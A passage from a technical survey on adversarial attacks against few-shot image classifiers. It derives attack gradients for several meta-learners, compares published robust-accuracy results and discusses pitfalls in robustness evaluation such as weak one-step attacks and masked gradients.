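gradient of (s_j − s_y) = 2Jᵀ(c_j − c_y).

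In the two-pixel example, J is the identity matrix and the gradient is 0.8 for both pixels, which matches the 1.6ε found earlier.

The head is linear, so any curve in the boundary between two classes comes from the backbone. Snell and colleagues suspected that a linear head works well because the backbone can learn all the nonlinearity the task needs. A linear head also makes the best direction in feature space obvious to an attacker, whose only difficulty is finding pixel changes that move the features that way.

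The gradient for a pair of classes contains only those two prototypes. If the conservation group replaced the other three frog species, the gradient for the remaining pair would stay the same, although the probabilities p_j that weight it in the loss would change.

### Ridge regression and support vector machines

R2-D2 fits its head by ridge regression. Bertinetto and colleagues stack the features of the support images as the rows of a matrix X and their labels as the rows of Y, with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The solution is

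W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y,

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Column k of W is the class vector w_k, and the score of class k is αw_k·φ(x) + β, with α and β learned during meta-training. The shift β cancels between classes, so

gradient of (s_j − s_y) = αJᵀ(w_j − w_y).

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so α doesn't change the step when only one wrong class contributes to the gradient. When several contribute, a larger α sharpens the softmax and shifts weight towards the highest-scoring wrong class.

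MetaOptNet's gradient has the same form, again with a learned scale in front, but the class vectors come from an SVM. Lee and colleagues choose them to minimise

½ × (sum of the squared lengths of the w_k) + C × (sum of the slacks ξ_n),

on the condition that for every support image n, the score of its own class exceeds the score of every other class by at least 1 − ξ_n. A slack lets an image fall short of the required gap at a price set by C.

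In R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, every class vector is a weighted sum of the support images' features. R2-D2's ridge regression and MetaOptNet's SVM can give any support image a positive or negative weight, whereas a prototype is the average of the features from its own class. Replacing the other three frog species changes the gradient for the remaining pair in R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, because the images of those three species helped determine both of the pair's class vectors.

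### Why a wide margin in feature space does not protect the pixels

An SVM's wide margin seems like it should protect against small perturbations. The distance from a support image's features to the boundary between classes y and j is the score gap divided by the length of w_y − w_j. Training widens the margin by keeping the gap at 1 or more while making the weight vectors short.

That margin is a distance between features, and the attacker's budget limits pixels. If the query's features lie at distance m from the boundary and u is the unit vector that points straight across it, the attacker needs a budget of about

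ε = m / (sum of the absolute entries of Jᵀu).

For a miniImageNet picture with m = 1, if every pixel value moves the features toward the boundary at a rate of 0.01, the rates sum to 212 and the attacker needs ε = 0.0047, or 1.2 brightness levels. If the rate is 0.0001, the attacker needs ε = 0.47, or 120 levels. The SVM and its margin could be the same in both cases.

The SVM's objective doesn't include J, the Jacobian of the features with respect to the pixels. Multiplying every feature by ten would make the margin ten times wider in feature space, but it would also multiply J by ten and leave the pixel threshold unchanged. To widen the margin in pixels, the solver would have to shrink Jᵀ(w_j − w_y) instead of the class vectors.

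The conditions also apply only to the support images. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the SVM separates five points in a space with thousands of dimensions. This is easy, and we can infer little from it about how close the queries will fall to the boundary. Consistent with this, Goldblum and colleagues found in experiments that the SVM head gave a normally trained MetaOptNet no protection.

### What the support set controls when the backbone is frozen

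In ProtoNets, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet, the support set affects the attack only through the class vectors. For a 5-way ProtoNet on miniImageNet, these vectors contain 5 × 1,600 = 8,000 numbers. The encoder's Jacobian with respect to the input depends on the image but not on the task.

A ProtoNet's five class vectors have only four independent differences, so only four dimensions of its 1,600-dimensional feature space affect how the five scores compare. An attacker could move the features a long way in the other 1,596 dimensions without changing the label. A good attack has to move them within those four dimensions. How easily it can do so depends on J, the Jacobian of the features with respect to the input, which is fixed before the learner sees any of the task's labelled examples.

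The group can therefore change the attacker's target by choosing other reference photographs, which may move some queries further from the boundary, but it cannot make the backbone less sensitive to small pixel changes. If tiny changes to a picture can push its features far in most directions, every task built on that backbone has the same weakness.

The choice of head affects clean accuracy less than you might expect from the heads' different formulas. When Goldblum and colleagues put an SVM head and a ridge regression head on the same backbone, the learners classified 73.15% and 73.02% of queries correctly on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet. The choice made a difference, however, once they had trained the backbone to resist attacks.

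### Scale-and-shift parameters inside the backbone

CNAPs also uses the support set to adjust the backbone. Requeima, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes*, did this with feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). An image network works in layers, each of which produces a stack of *feature maps*, grids that record where in the picture some pattern occurs. A FiLM layer replaces each map f_i with

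a_i f_i + b_i,

where the scale a_i and the shift b_i are two numbers that an adaptation network computes from the support set. Requeima and colleagues put a FiLM layer after every convolutional layer of an 18-layer network, and the FiLM parameters still made up less than 0.7% of the model. A second part of the adaptation network generates the class vectors from the adapted features of each class's support images.

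The attacker treats all these numbers as constants and follows

J_τᵀ(w_j − w_y),

where the subscript τ marks a Jacobian that belongs to one task. Each a_i multiplies every slope that passes through its map, so a map with a scale near zero carries almost none of the attack. The shifts b_i don't multiply any slopes, but they affect which units are active. A standard unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and no gradient passes through it then.

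For example, suppose a picture has two pixels, p and q, and the network has two feature maps of one number each, p + q and p − q. Let the head's weights satisfy w_j − w_y = (1, 1), so that increasing either feature raises the score of the wrong class j relative to that of the correct class y.

- With scales of 1 and 0.2, the gradient is (1 + 0.2, 1 − 0.2) = (1.2, 0.8), so the attacker brightens both pixels.
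- With scales of 0.2 and 1, it is (0.2 + 1, 0.2 − 1) = (1.2, −0.8), so the attacker brightens p and darkens q.

Both cases use the same picture, shared weights and head, and only the support set differs. With a frozen backbone, only a change in the class vectors could have produced this reversal. Requeima and colleagues found that adapting the backbone helped most when tasks came from different datasets, so the Jacobian probably varies more between a support set of frogs and one of handwritten characters than between two support sets of frogs.

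Simple CNAPs keeps the FiLM layers and drops the generated head. Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, score a class by a distance from its mean μ_k that takes account of how the features spread:

s_k = −½(φ(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Q_k⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_k).

The matrix Q_k combines the spread of the features within class k, their spread over the whole support set, and a constant that keeps the matrix invertible. With n support images in the class, the class's own spread gets a weight of n/(n + 1). Differentiating gives

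gradient of (s_j − s_y) = J_τᵀ[Q_y⁻¹(φ(x) − μ_y) − Q_j⁻¹(φ(x) − μ_j)].

Here the query's own features appear in the formula. The boundary in feature space is curved, and the best direction changes as the attack proceeds, even if J_τ stays constant.

One-shot tasks are an exception because a single image has no spread, so Bateni and colleagues set the class's own covariance term in Q_k to zero. All classes then share one matrix Q, and the query's features cancel from the gradient, which becomes J_τᵀQ⁻¹(μ_j − μ_y). The inverse gives extra weight to features that vary little across the support set. If two class means differ by 1 in each of two features, with variances of 1 and 0.01, the second feature counts a hundred times as much as the first, and the attacker will concentrate on pixels that change it.

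Oldewage and colleagues describe the head of their Simple CNAPs model as a ProtoNet head with Euclidean distance. The gradient with that head is 2J_τᵀ(c_j − c_y), so their experiments test the effect of FiLM layers but not of the curved boundary.

### MAML

MAML moves every weight. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, write the adaptation as K steps of gradient descent. With w⁽⁰⁾ as the meta-trained initial weights, η as the learning rate and ℓ as the loss on the support set, each step is

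w⁽ᵏ⁾ = w⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − η × gradient of ℓ at w⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.

The adapted parameters are ψ = w⁽ᴷ⁾. Goldblum and colleagues used ten steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The attacker holds ψ constant, as before. For a network with a linear last layer, this gives

gradient of (s_j − s_y) = J_ψᵀ(w_j − w_y),

where both the Jacobian and the class vectors now depend on the support set.

MAML's Jacobian can differ from task to task more than that of CNAPs, since every weight may change, but the difference may be small in practice. Wang and colleagues cite Raghu and colleagues (2019), who stopped MAML from adapting its backbone and found that it generalised as well as before. If adapting the backbone adds so little accuracy, the adapted Jacobians are probably close to the one at the initial weights, and MAML resembles the frozen-backbone learners more than its definition suggests.

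### Learners that adapt to their queries

So far ψ has depended on the support set alone. Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TaskNorm*, distinguish two kinds of prediction, with S for the support set and x₁, …, x_m for the queries:

- non-transductive: p(y_i | x_i, S)
- transductive: p(y_i | x₁, …, x_m, S)

A transductive learner uses the whole batch of queries to label each one. The other queries are unlabelled, but they show where the pictures cluster, and *A Maximum Log-Likelihood Method for Imbalanced Few-Shot Learning Tasks* (2022) attributes the higher accuracy of transductive methods to this extra information. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026) describes several methods designed to work this way. Transductive Propagation Networks (TPN) build a graph that links similar pictures and pass labels along it from the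 support images to the queries. LaplacianShot keeps the features fixed and adds a term that encourages neighbouring queries to share a label. TIM adjusts the classifier to make its predictions on the query set as informative as possible. The 2026 paper's own method computes new coordinates for each task from all the pictures in that task, then refines the prototypes in those coordinates.

PT-MAP, another such method, assigns all the queries at once and requires every class to receive the same share. With 75 queries and five species, each species must get 15 queries' worth of probability. An attacker who pushes one picture into a class therefore forces the other pictures to give up an equal amount of probability for that class. The method relies strongly on the rest of the batch. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (2022) reports that, even without an attacker, PT-MAP's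 accuracy on 5-way tasks fell by 18 to 20% when the classes appeared in random proportions instead of equal ones.

### Batch normalisation in MAML

MAML's standard code is transductive for a less obvious reason. Deep image networks usually contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each internal value a to

(a − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over a batch of pictures. (A learned scale and shift follow.) An ordinary classifier uses averages stored during training when it is tested, so each picture gets the same result whatever the rest of the batch contains. MAML's code computes μ and σ from the batch of queries instead.

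*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) pointed out that Finn and colleagues had evaluated MAML in this way. The MAML figures given earlier for Omniglot and miniImageNet come from that evaluation, and papers often compare them with figures for non-transductive learners. Sharing statistics between queries raised the accuracy of Reptile, the 2018 paper's own algorithm, from 47.07% to 49.97% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet.

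Bronskill and colleagues tested a first-order version of MAML with several ways of computing the statistics. The table gives its accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks.

| Source of the mean and standard deviation | Omniglot | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All the queries together | 98.4% | 45.5% |
| The query batch, but with one query at a time | 21.6% | 26.9% |
| Averages stored during meta-training | 20.1% | 20.1% |
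| The support set (MetaBN) | 91.8% | 41.6% |
| The support set and the query itself (TaskNorm-I) | 94.4% | 42.4% |

The first two rows describe the same trained model on the same kind of task. On Omniglot, the model's accuracy falls almost to chance when it receives queries one at a time, so the label it gives a picture depends heavily on the other queries in the batch.

A designer can remove this dependence, as the last two rows show, but accuracy on miniImageNet drops by about three or four points. On the larger and more varied META-DATASET, there was no overall loss, and TaskNorm-I ranked ahead of the transductive version on average with both CNAPs and ProtoNets. CNAPs as Requeima and colleagues built it also avoids the dependence, because its statistics stay fixed after the backbone is first trained.

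MetaBN and TaskNorm change the attack by taking their normalization statistics from the support set, so J varies with the task even in a ProtoNet whose weights never change. In TaskNorm, the query also contributes to its own statistics, and the attacker has to include that effect in the gradient. Neither method lets one query influence another.

### How one perturbed query changes another's label

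Normalisation over a batch is the simplest case. Suppose five query pictures produce the values 1, 2, 3.1, 4 and 5 at some point in the network. Their mean is 3.02, so the third value is positive after the mean is subtracted. If an attacker alters the last picture to raise its value from 5 to 6, the mean becomes 3.22 and the third value becomes negative. If the label depended on that sign, the third picture's label would change even though the attacker altered only the last picture.

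In a larger batch, each query has less effect on the others. At a single normalisation layer with 75 queries, each query influences another query's value very roughly 1/75 as much as it influences its own. But these effects can add up if the attacker controls several queries.

Learners that refine their prototypes with the queries can have the same weakness. The earlier two-pixel ProtoNet has prototypes (0.3, 0.3) for A and (0.7, 0.7) for B, each the mean of two support examples. Suppose the learner labels all the queries, recomputes each prototype as the mean of the class's support examples and the queries just assigned to that class, and then labels the queries again. The three queries all belong to class A. Two are at (0.4, 0.5), and the third, the victim, is at (0.49, 0.49).

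The attacker controls the first two pictures and can change each of their pixel values by 0.06. As before, this change moves a picture to (0.46, 0.56), just inside class B.

| Pictures perturbed | New prototype A | New prototype B | Victim's squared distance to A | To B | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.378, 0.418) | (0.700, 0.700) | 0.018 | 0.088 | A |
| One | (0.373, 0.398) | (0.620, 0.653) | 0.022 | 0.044 | A |
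| Both | (0.363, 0.363) | (0.580, 0.630) | 0.032 | 0.028 | B |

Each perturbed picture moves prototype B closer to the victim's picture, and after the second one the learner classifies the victim's picture as B. The support set is clean and the victim's picture is unchanged. The attacker has in effect poisoned the adaptation by perturbing only test inputs, so the attack doesn't fit the usual division between query attacks and support attacks.

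### Computing the attack on a transductive learner

The term dψ/dδ, which was zero for the other learners, is no longer zero, so the attacker has to differentiate through the adaptation. The attacker also needs to know the other queries in the batch.

The extra term is easy to compute for batch normalisation, because the backward pass includes the batch statistics automatically if the attacker passes the whole batch through the network together. In a batch of 75, an attacker who only wants to change their own picture's label loses little by ignoring the term. An attacker targeting other people's pictures needs it, because the perturbed picture affects the others only through the batch statistics.

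Learners that refine their answer over many rounds are harder to attack, because the attacker has to compute the gradient through every round. In the example above, the gradient would also be zero almost everywhere, because the learner assigned each query wholly to one class. If the learner instead gave each query a probability for each class, the attacker would have a usable gradient.

How the queries are batched also affects the accuracy measured under attack. Attacking MAML's queries one at a time, with statistics from the query batch, means attacking a classifier that hardly works even on clean pictures. Perturbing all 75 queries together to maximise their total loss lets each perturbation harm the other 74 pictures as well as its own. This measures accuracy under a joint attack, which can be lower than the accuracy when an attacker controls a single query.

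The closest evidence comes from attacks on *test-time adaptation*, in which an ordinary classifier recalibrates itself on each batch of test pictures to cope with changed conditions. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced an attack that uses a few malicious pictures to cause errors on others in the batch. The malicious pictures shift the normalisation statistics layer by layer and distort any weights that the system updates on the batch. In TENT, a widely used method, these weights are the scale and shift of the normalisation layers, which it adjusts to make its predictions more confident. *MedBN* (2024), which proposes a defence, attributes the vulnerability to the system adapting to the test pictures before it labels them.

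MAML's code follows the same order of events and uses the same formula for the statistics, so the first route should exist there too. However, these attacks targeted classifiers with fixed categories, so they do not show how much damage a few perturbed queries could do to TIM or PT-MAP.

An attacker may do better without differentiating through the adaptation. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) studied defences that retrain on the test inputs to try to resist attacks on them. The obvious white-box attack treats this as two nested optimisation problems, one for the attacker and one for the learner. A different attack did much better by looking for perturbations that work against a small set of representative models that the adaptation might produce. Each of those models is fixed, so the attacker can use its ordinary gradient.

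## How far accuracy falls when the attacker knows everything

On colour photographs, a white-box attacker can make an undefended few-shot learner misclassify almost every query. An early test showed much less damage because it used a weak attack. All the tasks in this section are 5-way, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. The attackers left the support sets clean.

### One step (2018)

In *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked MAML and Matching Networks, an older learner that labels a query by its similarity to the support examples. They used the one-step FGSM attack with ε = 2 and ε = 0.2 on miniImageNet and on few-shot tasks they built from CIFAR-100. MAML took ten gradient steps on each support set before the attack.

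| Task | Learner | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.2 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | MAML | 48.47% | 42.13% | 28.63% |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | Matching Networks | 43.87% | 36.14% | 30.02% |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | MAML | 61.45% | 53.05% | 36.65% |
| miniImageNet, 5-shot | Matching Networks | 55.99% | 44.91% | 33.73% |
| CIFAR-100, 1-shot | MAML | 57.67% | 43.30% | 26.40% |
| CIFAR-100, 1-shot | Matching Networks | 47.94% | 39.03% | 25.06% |
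| CIFAR-100, 5-shot | MAML | 74.03% | 54.15% | 31.29% |
| CIFAR-100, 5-shot | Matching Networks | 62.95% | 47.14% | 28.14% |

Every figure stays above 20%. MAML kept about 60% of its clean accuracy on 5-shot miniImageNet, so a reader in 2018 could have concluded that few-shot learners were fragile but still useful under attack.

### Twenty steps (2019)

Goldblum and colleagues used PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, and tested each learner on 150,000 queries. The table gives the clean accuracies and, in the last column, the accuracies under attack.

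| Learner | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 43.26% | 70.23% | 59.56% | 79.66% | 0.00% on all four |
| R2-D2 | 55.22% | 73.02% | 68.36% | 82.81% | 0.00% on all four |
| MetaOptNet | 60.65% | 78.12% | 70.99% | 84.11% | 0.00% on all four |
| MAML | 45.04% | 60.25% | – | – | 0.03% on both |

An accuracy that rounds to 0.00% on 150,000 queries means the learner got at most seven right. MAML's 0.03% is about 45 right, while random guessing would get about 30,000.

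Going from one support example per class to five raised clean accuracy on miniImageNet by 15 to 27 points but did not change accuracy under attack. MetaOptNet beat ProtoNet by 17 points on clean 1-shot tasks, but both scored zero under attack. These results fit the earlier argument that the weakness lies in the frozen backbone.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Goldblum and colleagues' paper objected that MAML should score 63% on clean 5-shot miniImageNet, not the 60% they reported. Slight undertraining would matter in a comparison of clean accuracy, but a three-point difference matters little here because the attack lowers accuracy by 60 points.

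### A quarter of the budget (2021)

Wang and colleagues attacked MAML with ten steps of PGD and a budget of only 2/255. Across 2,400 one-shot miniImageNet tasks, its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 3.17%. With ResNet-18, a larger backbone, it fell from 43.1% to 5.35%. On CIFAR-FS they raised the budget to 8/255, and accuracy fell from 51.07% to 0.24% with one example per class and from 67.2% to 0.23% with five.

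They also tested a network trained in the ordinary way on the whole dataset, without episodes. Its accuracy was 29.74% on clean images and 3.51% under the attack, so meta-training does not seem to be the source of the weakness.

A year later, *Robust Few-shot Learning Without Using any Adversarial Samples* (Nayak, Rawal and colleagues, 2022) reported the same result for a transductive learner. The learner fine-tuned all the weights of a conventionally trained 12-layer ResNet on each task, using both the support set and the unlabelled queries. PGD cut accuracy on miniImageNet from 59.87% to 0.00% in the 1-shot setting and from 75.88% to 0.00% in the 5-shot setting. The attack came after the fine-tuning, so these figures don't show what happens when the learner adapts to queries that an attacker has already altered.

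### Why the first figures were so mild

The ε = 2 in Yin and colleagues' 2018 figures probably refers to a pixel scale of 0 to 255, but they did not state the scale, and the figures can't be compared with later ones without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 2 would let the attacker replace any picture with any other, and 0.2 would be 51 brightness levels. MAML lost only six points at 0.2 on 1-shot miniImageNet, which is hard to believe for such a large change, since Goodfellow and colleagues caused 87% errors on CIFAR-10 with half as much. On a scale from 0 to 255, 0.2 is a fifth of one brightness level, so a small loss is plausible. Wang and colleagues also write "ε = 2" when they mean 2/255. However, a program that standardises pixels in some other way would give a different reading.

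If so, three papers attacked MAML on the same kind of task, 1-shot miniImageNet, and their results can be lined up.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step, ε = 2 (Yin and colleagues) | 48.47% | 28.63% |
| 10 steps, ε = 2/255 (Wang and colleagues) | 43.6% | 3.17% |
| 20 steps, ε = 8/255 (Goldblum and colleagues) | 45.04% | 0.03% |

Increasing the attack from one step to ten, with the same perturbation budget, lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Quadrupling the budget and doubling the steps then lowered it by only three more, because accuracy was already close to zero. Most of the gap between the 2018 result and the later ones comes from the number of steps, although the implementations differed, so the contributions of steps and budget can only be separated approximately.

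The 2018 figures show that the damage from the single-step attack grows more slowly than its budget. On 1-shot miniImageNet, a budget of 0.2 lowered MAML's accuracy by 6.3 points, and a budget ten times larger lowered it by 19.8, about three times as much. Some slowing is normal because the most fragile queries are misclassified first, but FGSM's linear approximation also gets worse as the budget grows.

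The weak attack also made ADML, the version of MAML that Yin and colleagues proposed as a defence, look more robust than it was. They measured 57.03% accuracy under attack on 5-shot miniImageNet at ε = 2. When Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt ADML and attacked it with 20 steps at 8/255, its accuracy was 18.49%, which is below chance. Their attack also had a larger perturbation budget, so the extra steps explain only part of the drop.

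### Why handwritten characters hold out better

Omniglot is the exception in the 2019 results. Under the same attack of 20 steps at 8/255, MAML's accuracy fell from 97.12% to 82.28% on 5-shot tasks and from 91.50% to 68.46% on 1-shot tasks. The 5-shot error rate still rose from about 3% to 18%, but accuracy did not collapse as it did on photographs.

The pictures themselves explain much of the difference. Each pixel of a character is close to either ink or paper, and 8 brightness levels are only 3% of the distance between the two. Take a ProtoNet without a backbone and a 1-shot task with two classes, A and B, whose support drawings differ in k pixels. Suppose a query of class A matches A's drawing in k − w of those pixels and B's drawing in the other w. Its margin is

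(k − w) − w = k − 2w.

The attacker can push the k − w pixels that match A towards B. The other w already have B's value and cannot go further. Each pixel that moves by ε reduces the margin by 2ε, so the label flips when ε exceeds

(k − 2w) / (2(k − w)).

If the drawings differ in 100 pixels and the query matches the wrong one in 30 of them, the threshold is 40/140 = 0.286, or 73 brightness levels. A budget of 8 levels is enough only if the query matches the wrong drawing in at least 49 of the 100 pixels, which means it is almost equally close to both drawings before the attack. In photographs, two classes may differ slightly at thousands of pixels, and the earlier ProtoNet example with 21,168 pixel values had a threshold far below one brightness level.

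MAML has a backbone, which can amplify small changes. This is presumably why it lost 15 to 23 points when the simple calculation predicts almost no loss. Omniglot is also an easier task, so fewer queries start near a boundary. Goldblum and colleagues tested only MAML on Omniglot, so we can't tell how ProtoNets or R2-D2 would have done.

The 82% accuracy on Omniglot holds only for a perturbation budget of 8/255. Characters stay readable under much larger budgets, such as the 64/255 that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool digit classifiers with a single-step attack.

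### How a robustness figure can be too high

Mistakes in these measurements mostly overstate robustness. The attacker needs only one perturbation that works, so a robust accuracy of 0.00% can be trusted as long as the altered pictures are within the budget, whereas a better attack could lower a figure of 60%. The results on undefended learners are therefore much more reliable than most claims of robustness.

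Researchers still use one-step attacks such as FGSM. *ANROT-HELANet* (Lee, Dam and colleagues, 2025) uses FGSM to claim that a few-shot learner is robust up to ε = 0.30, and describes applying the attack to the network's internal feature maps rather than to the pixels. On 5-shot miniImageNet, the learner kept 66.0% accuracy at that budget. But the same network without adversarial training kept 50.5% at ε = 0.10 and 35.6% at ε = 0.30, whereas PGD took four undefended learners to almost zero at 8/255, or about 0.03. Either the attack is weak or the two kinds of ε are not comparable, since changing a feature by 0.30 is not the same as changing a pixel by 0.30. Either way, the 66.0% result does not show how well the learner would withstand PGD on its input images. A simple check is to run the attack on an undefended learner first. If accuracy on photographs stays well above zero, the attack is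 too weak to test a defence.

In *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) tested one method, with one type of backbone, on 1-shot miniImageNet under two sets of published conditions. Its accuracy was 21.38% under the conditions of Goldblum and colleagues and 35.59% under those of Wang and colleagues, which allow perturbations only a quarter as large. The two results are in separate tables, so a reader comparing figures across them could mistake the 14-point difference for an improvement in the method.

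*Too few starts.* An unlucky random start can miss a perturbation that another would find. If a start succeeds on some query with probability p, the query survives n starts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, it survives one start 90% of the time and 20 starts 12% of the time. For p = 0.01, it still survives 20 starts 82% of the time. In the restart test described earlier, going from one start to 20 lowered the hardened R2-D2's accuracy on miniImageNet by only about one point, so few of the queries that survived the first start can have had p = 0.1. Restarts do not protect against every error, because they all follow the gradient of the same loss.

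Accuracy on CIFAR-FS puzzlingly rose in the same test, from 44.80% to 46.57%, and chance does not explain this well. Goldblum and colleagues put their standard error at no more than 0.13 points, which is somewhat low because it treats queries from the same task as independent. Subramanya and Pirsiavash, who averaged over 1,000 tasks, give 95% intervals of about ±0.7 points for similar measurements. At 75 queries per task, 150,000 queries would be 2,000 tasks, which would narrow the interval to about ±0.5 points, still much less than the rise of 1.77. The two figures may come from different training runs, or the two attack programs may have differed in some other way. The same results also give the hardened learner's accuracy under DeepFool as exactly 14.45% on both miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, which looks like a copying error. It is safest to read the two earlier CIFAR-FS figures as "about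 45%".

If an attack stops at the first wrong label, its images can easily return to the correct label, which makes the learner look more robust than it is. This can happen if the program rounds pixels to whole brightness levels before scoring, or if it normalises with statistics from the query batch, which shift as the other images change. Running every step avoids most of this, provided the program keeps the most damaging image it has found, since a search with fixed-size steps can also return to the correct label.

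An attack can fail because of masked gradients, meaning that a damaging perturbation exists but the gradient does not lead to it. The ProtoNet described earlier, whose probabilities round to zero, is an example. More steps and more starts do not help there, because the gradient is zero at every point the search visits. The attacker needs a different loss or an attack that does not use gradients.

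### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines several of these remedies and has become the usual test for ordinary classifiers. It runs four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as robust only if all of them fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which used it on 1,024 pictures at several budgets, gives the four as follows:

- untargeted Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
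- targeted Auto-PGD with the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR) loss
- a targeted version of the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients.

The DLR loss is designed to avoid rounding. In its simplest, untargeted form, it is

(highest score of a wrong class − score of the correct class) / (highest score − third-highest score).

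Suppose a ProtoNet gives the correct class a score of −900 and the four wrong ones −1,100, −1,200, −1,300 and −1,400. The softmax gives the highest-scoring wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The DLR loss is −200/300 = −0.67, and its gradient is usable. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the DLR loss unchanged, so large scores alone cannot make a learner appear robust to an attack that uses it.

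Croce and Hein introduced the method in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) and used it to retest defences for ordinary classifiers. In all but one case, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 of 49 cases and more than 30 points in 8. In the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used 200 steps of PGD with 180 restarts, which took much more computation.

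For undefended few-shot learners, AutoAttack has little left to find. Nayak and colleagues ran it on their transductive learner with CIFAR-FS tasks:

| Task | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-shot | 68.40% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 5-shot | 81.81% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

The defence removes fine detail from the pictures and also fine-tunes on the queries. On 1-shot tasks, the defended learner kept 60.55% accuracy under PGD and 62.05% under AutoAttack. On 5-shot tasks, it kept 75.93% and 77.08%. AutoAttack contains two improved versions of PGD, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much, but it reduced accuracy less in 11 of the 12 comparisons reported for variants of the defence. PGD must have fooled the learner on some queries where all four of AutoAttack's components failed. If a query counted as robust only when it survived both attacks, 1-shot accuracy could not exceed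 60.55%.

On 1-shot miniImageNet, PGD lowered the defended learner's accuracy only from 54.05% to 53.63%. When an attack fails on more than 99% of the correctly labelled queries, the cause is more often a gradient that does not work than a very good defence. Much of the protection also depends on adapting to the queries. When the learner fine-tuned on the support set alone, its accuracy under PGD on 1-shot CIFAR-FS was 41.55%.

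The defence may still work, but it needs to be tested with an *adaptive* attack, one designed with knowledge of how the defence works. Here, that attack would have to follow the gradient through both the filtering and the fine-tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each attack has converged. AutoAttack automates the last two, but it isn't adaptive because it uses the same four attacks on every model.

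AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robustness. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes a successor that learns good starting directions for each model and stops attacking the images that are hardest to attack. The paper reports that, in tests on 47 defended models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this attack lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did and used less computation.

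### Is the standard test too harsh?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the usual budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong. (RobustBench is a public ranking of defences that relies on AutoAttack.) The paper found that even simple detectors recognised nearly all of the pictures AutoAttack altered at that budget, so a real attacker would rarely get one past a system that checked for them. This matters for estimates of practical risk, but it is less reassuring for few-shot learners, because MAML's accuracy had already fallen to 3.17% at 2/255.

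In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, AutoAttack left nearly all the models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Its results could not separate them, so the researchers chose a milder test. The 2019 results on few-shot learners have the same defect. ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet all scored 0.00%, so almost every query has a threshold below 8/255, but the scores do not show how far below, or whether one learner's thresholds are higher than another's. Accuracy at a series of small budgets would show both. Wang and colleagues plotted such a curve for MAML, from 0 to 10/255, and the 2018 figures for ε = 0.2 suggest that accuracy may begin to fall at budgets smaller than a single brightness level.

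### A bound from the other side

*Verification* gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Subramanya and Pirsiavash used interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and computes, layer by layer, the range each unit of the network can take. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label. The ranges widen at each layer, so the method proves very little about a normally trained network, and the backbone has to be trained to keep them narrow.

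They did this for 1-shot CIFAR-FS tasks with a budget of 8/255 and a head that labels each query by the nearest class average, as a ProtoNet does. The learner got 37.72% of clean queries right and 28.12% under 20-step PGD, and the method verified 23.25%. The learner's accuracy under the strongest possible attack within the budget therefore lies between 23.25% and 28.12%. The guarantee came with much lower clean accuracy. With the same head and ordinary adversarial training, the learner got 48.89% of clean queries right and 27.16% under PGD.

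## Attacks that do not know the model or its support set

The attacks described so far use the backbone's weights, the adaptation rule, the support set and the query's true label. A real attacker may lack some or all of these, but can use a substitute for each one.

| What the attacker lacks | What can replace it |
|---|---|
| True label | The label the classifier gives to the unaltered query |
| Support set | Other pictures of the same classes, or a target in feature space |
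| Adaptation rule | Any simple head on the same backbone |
| Backbone weights | Another network, or repeated model calls |

Using the predicted label costs almost nothing, but the other replacements can cost more.

### Guessing the support set

Someone attacking the frog classifier could collect other photographs of the same five species, run the adaptation on them, and use the resulting classifier to work out how to perturb the query.

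Suppose that, in the two-pixel example, the attacker has seen only one of the two support examples of each class. In every possible pair, B's example is brighter at both pixels, so the attacker brightens both pixels of the query by the full 0.06 and gets the same altered picture as someone who knows all four examples. Errors in the estimated prototypes affect the attack here only if they change the sign of a slope.

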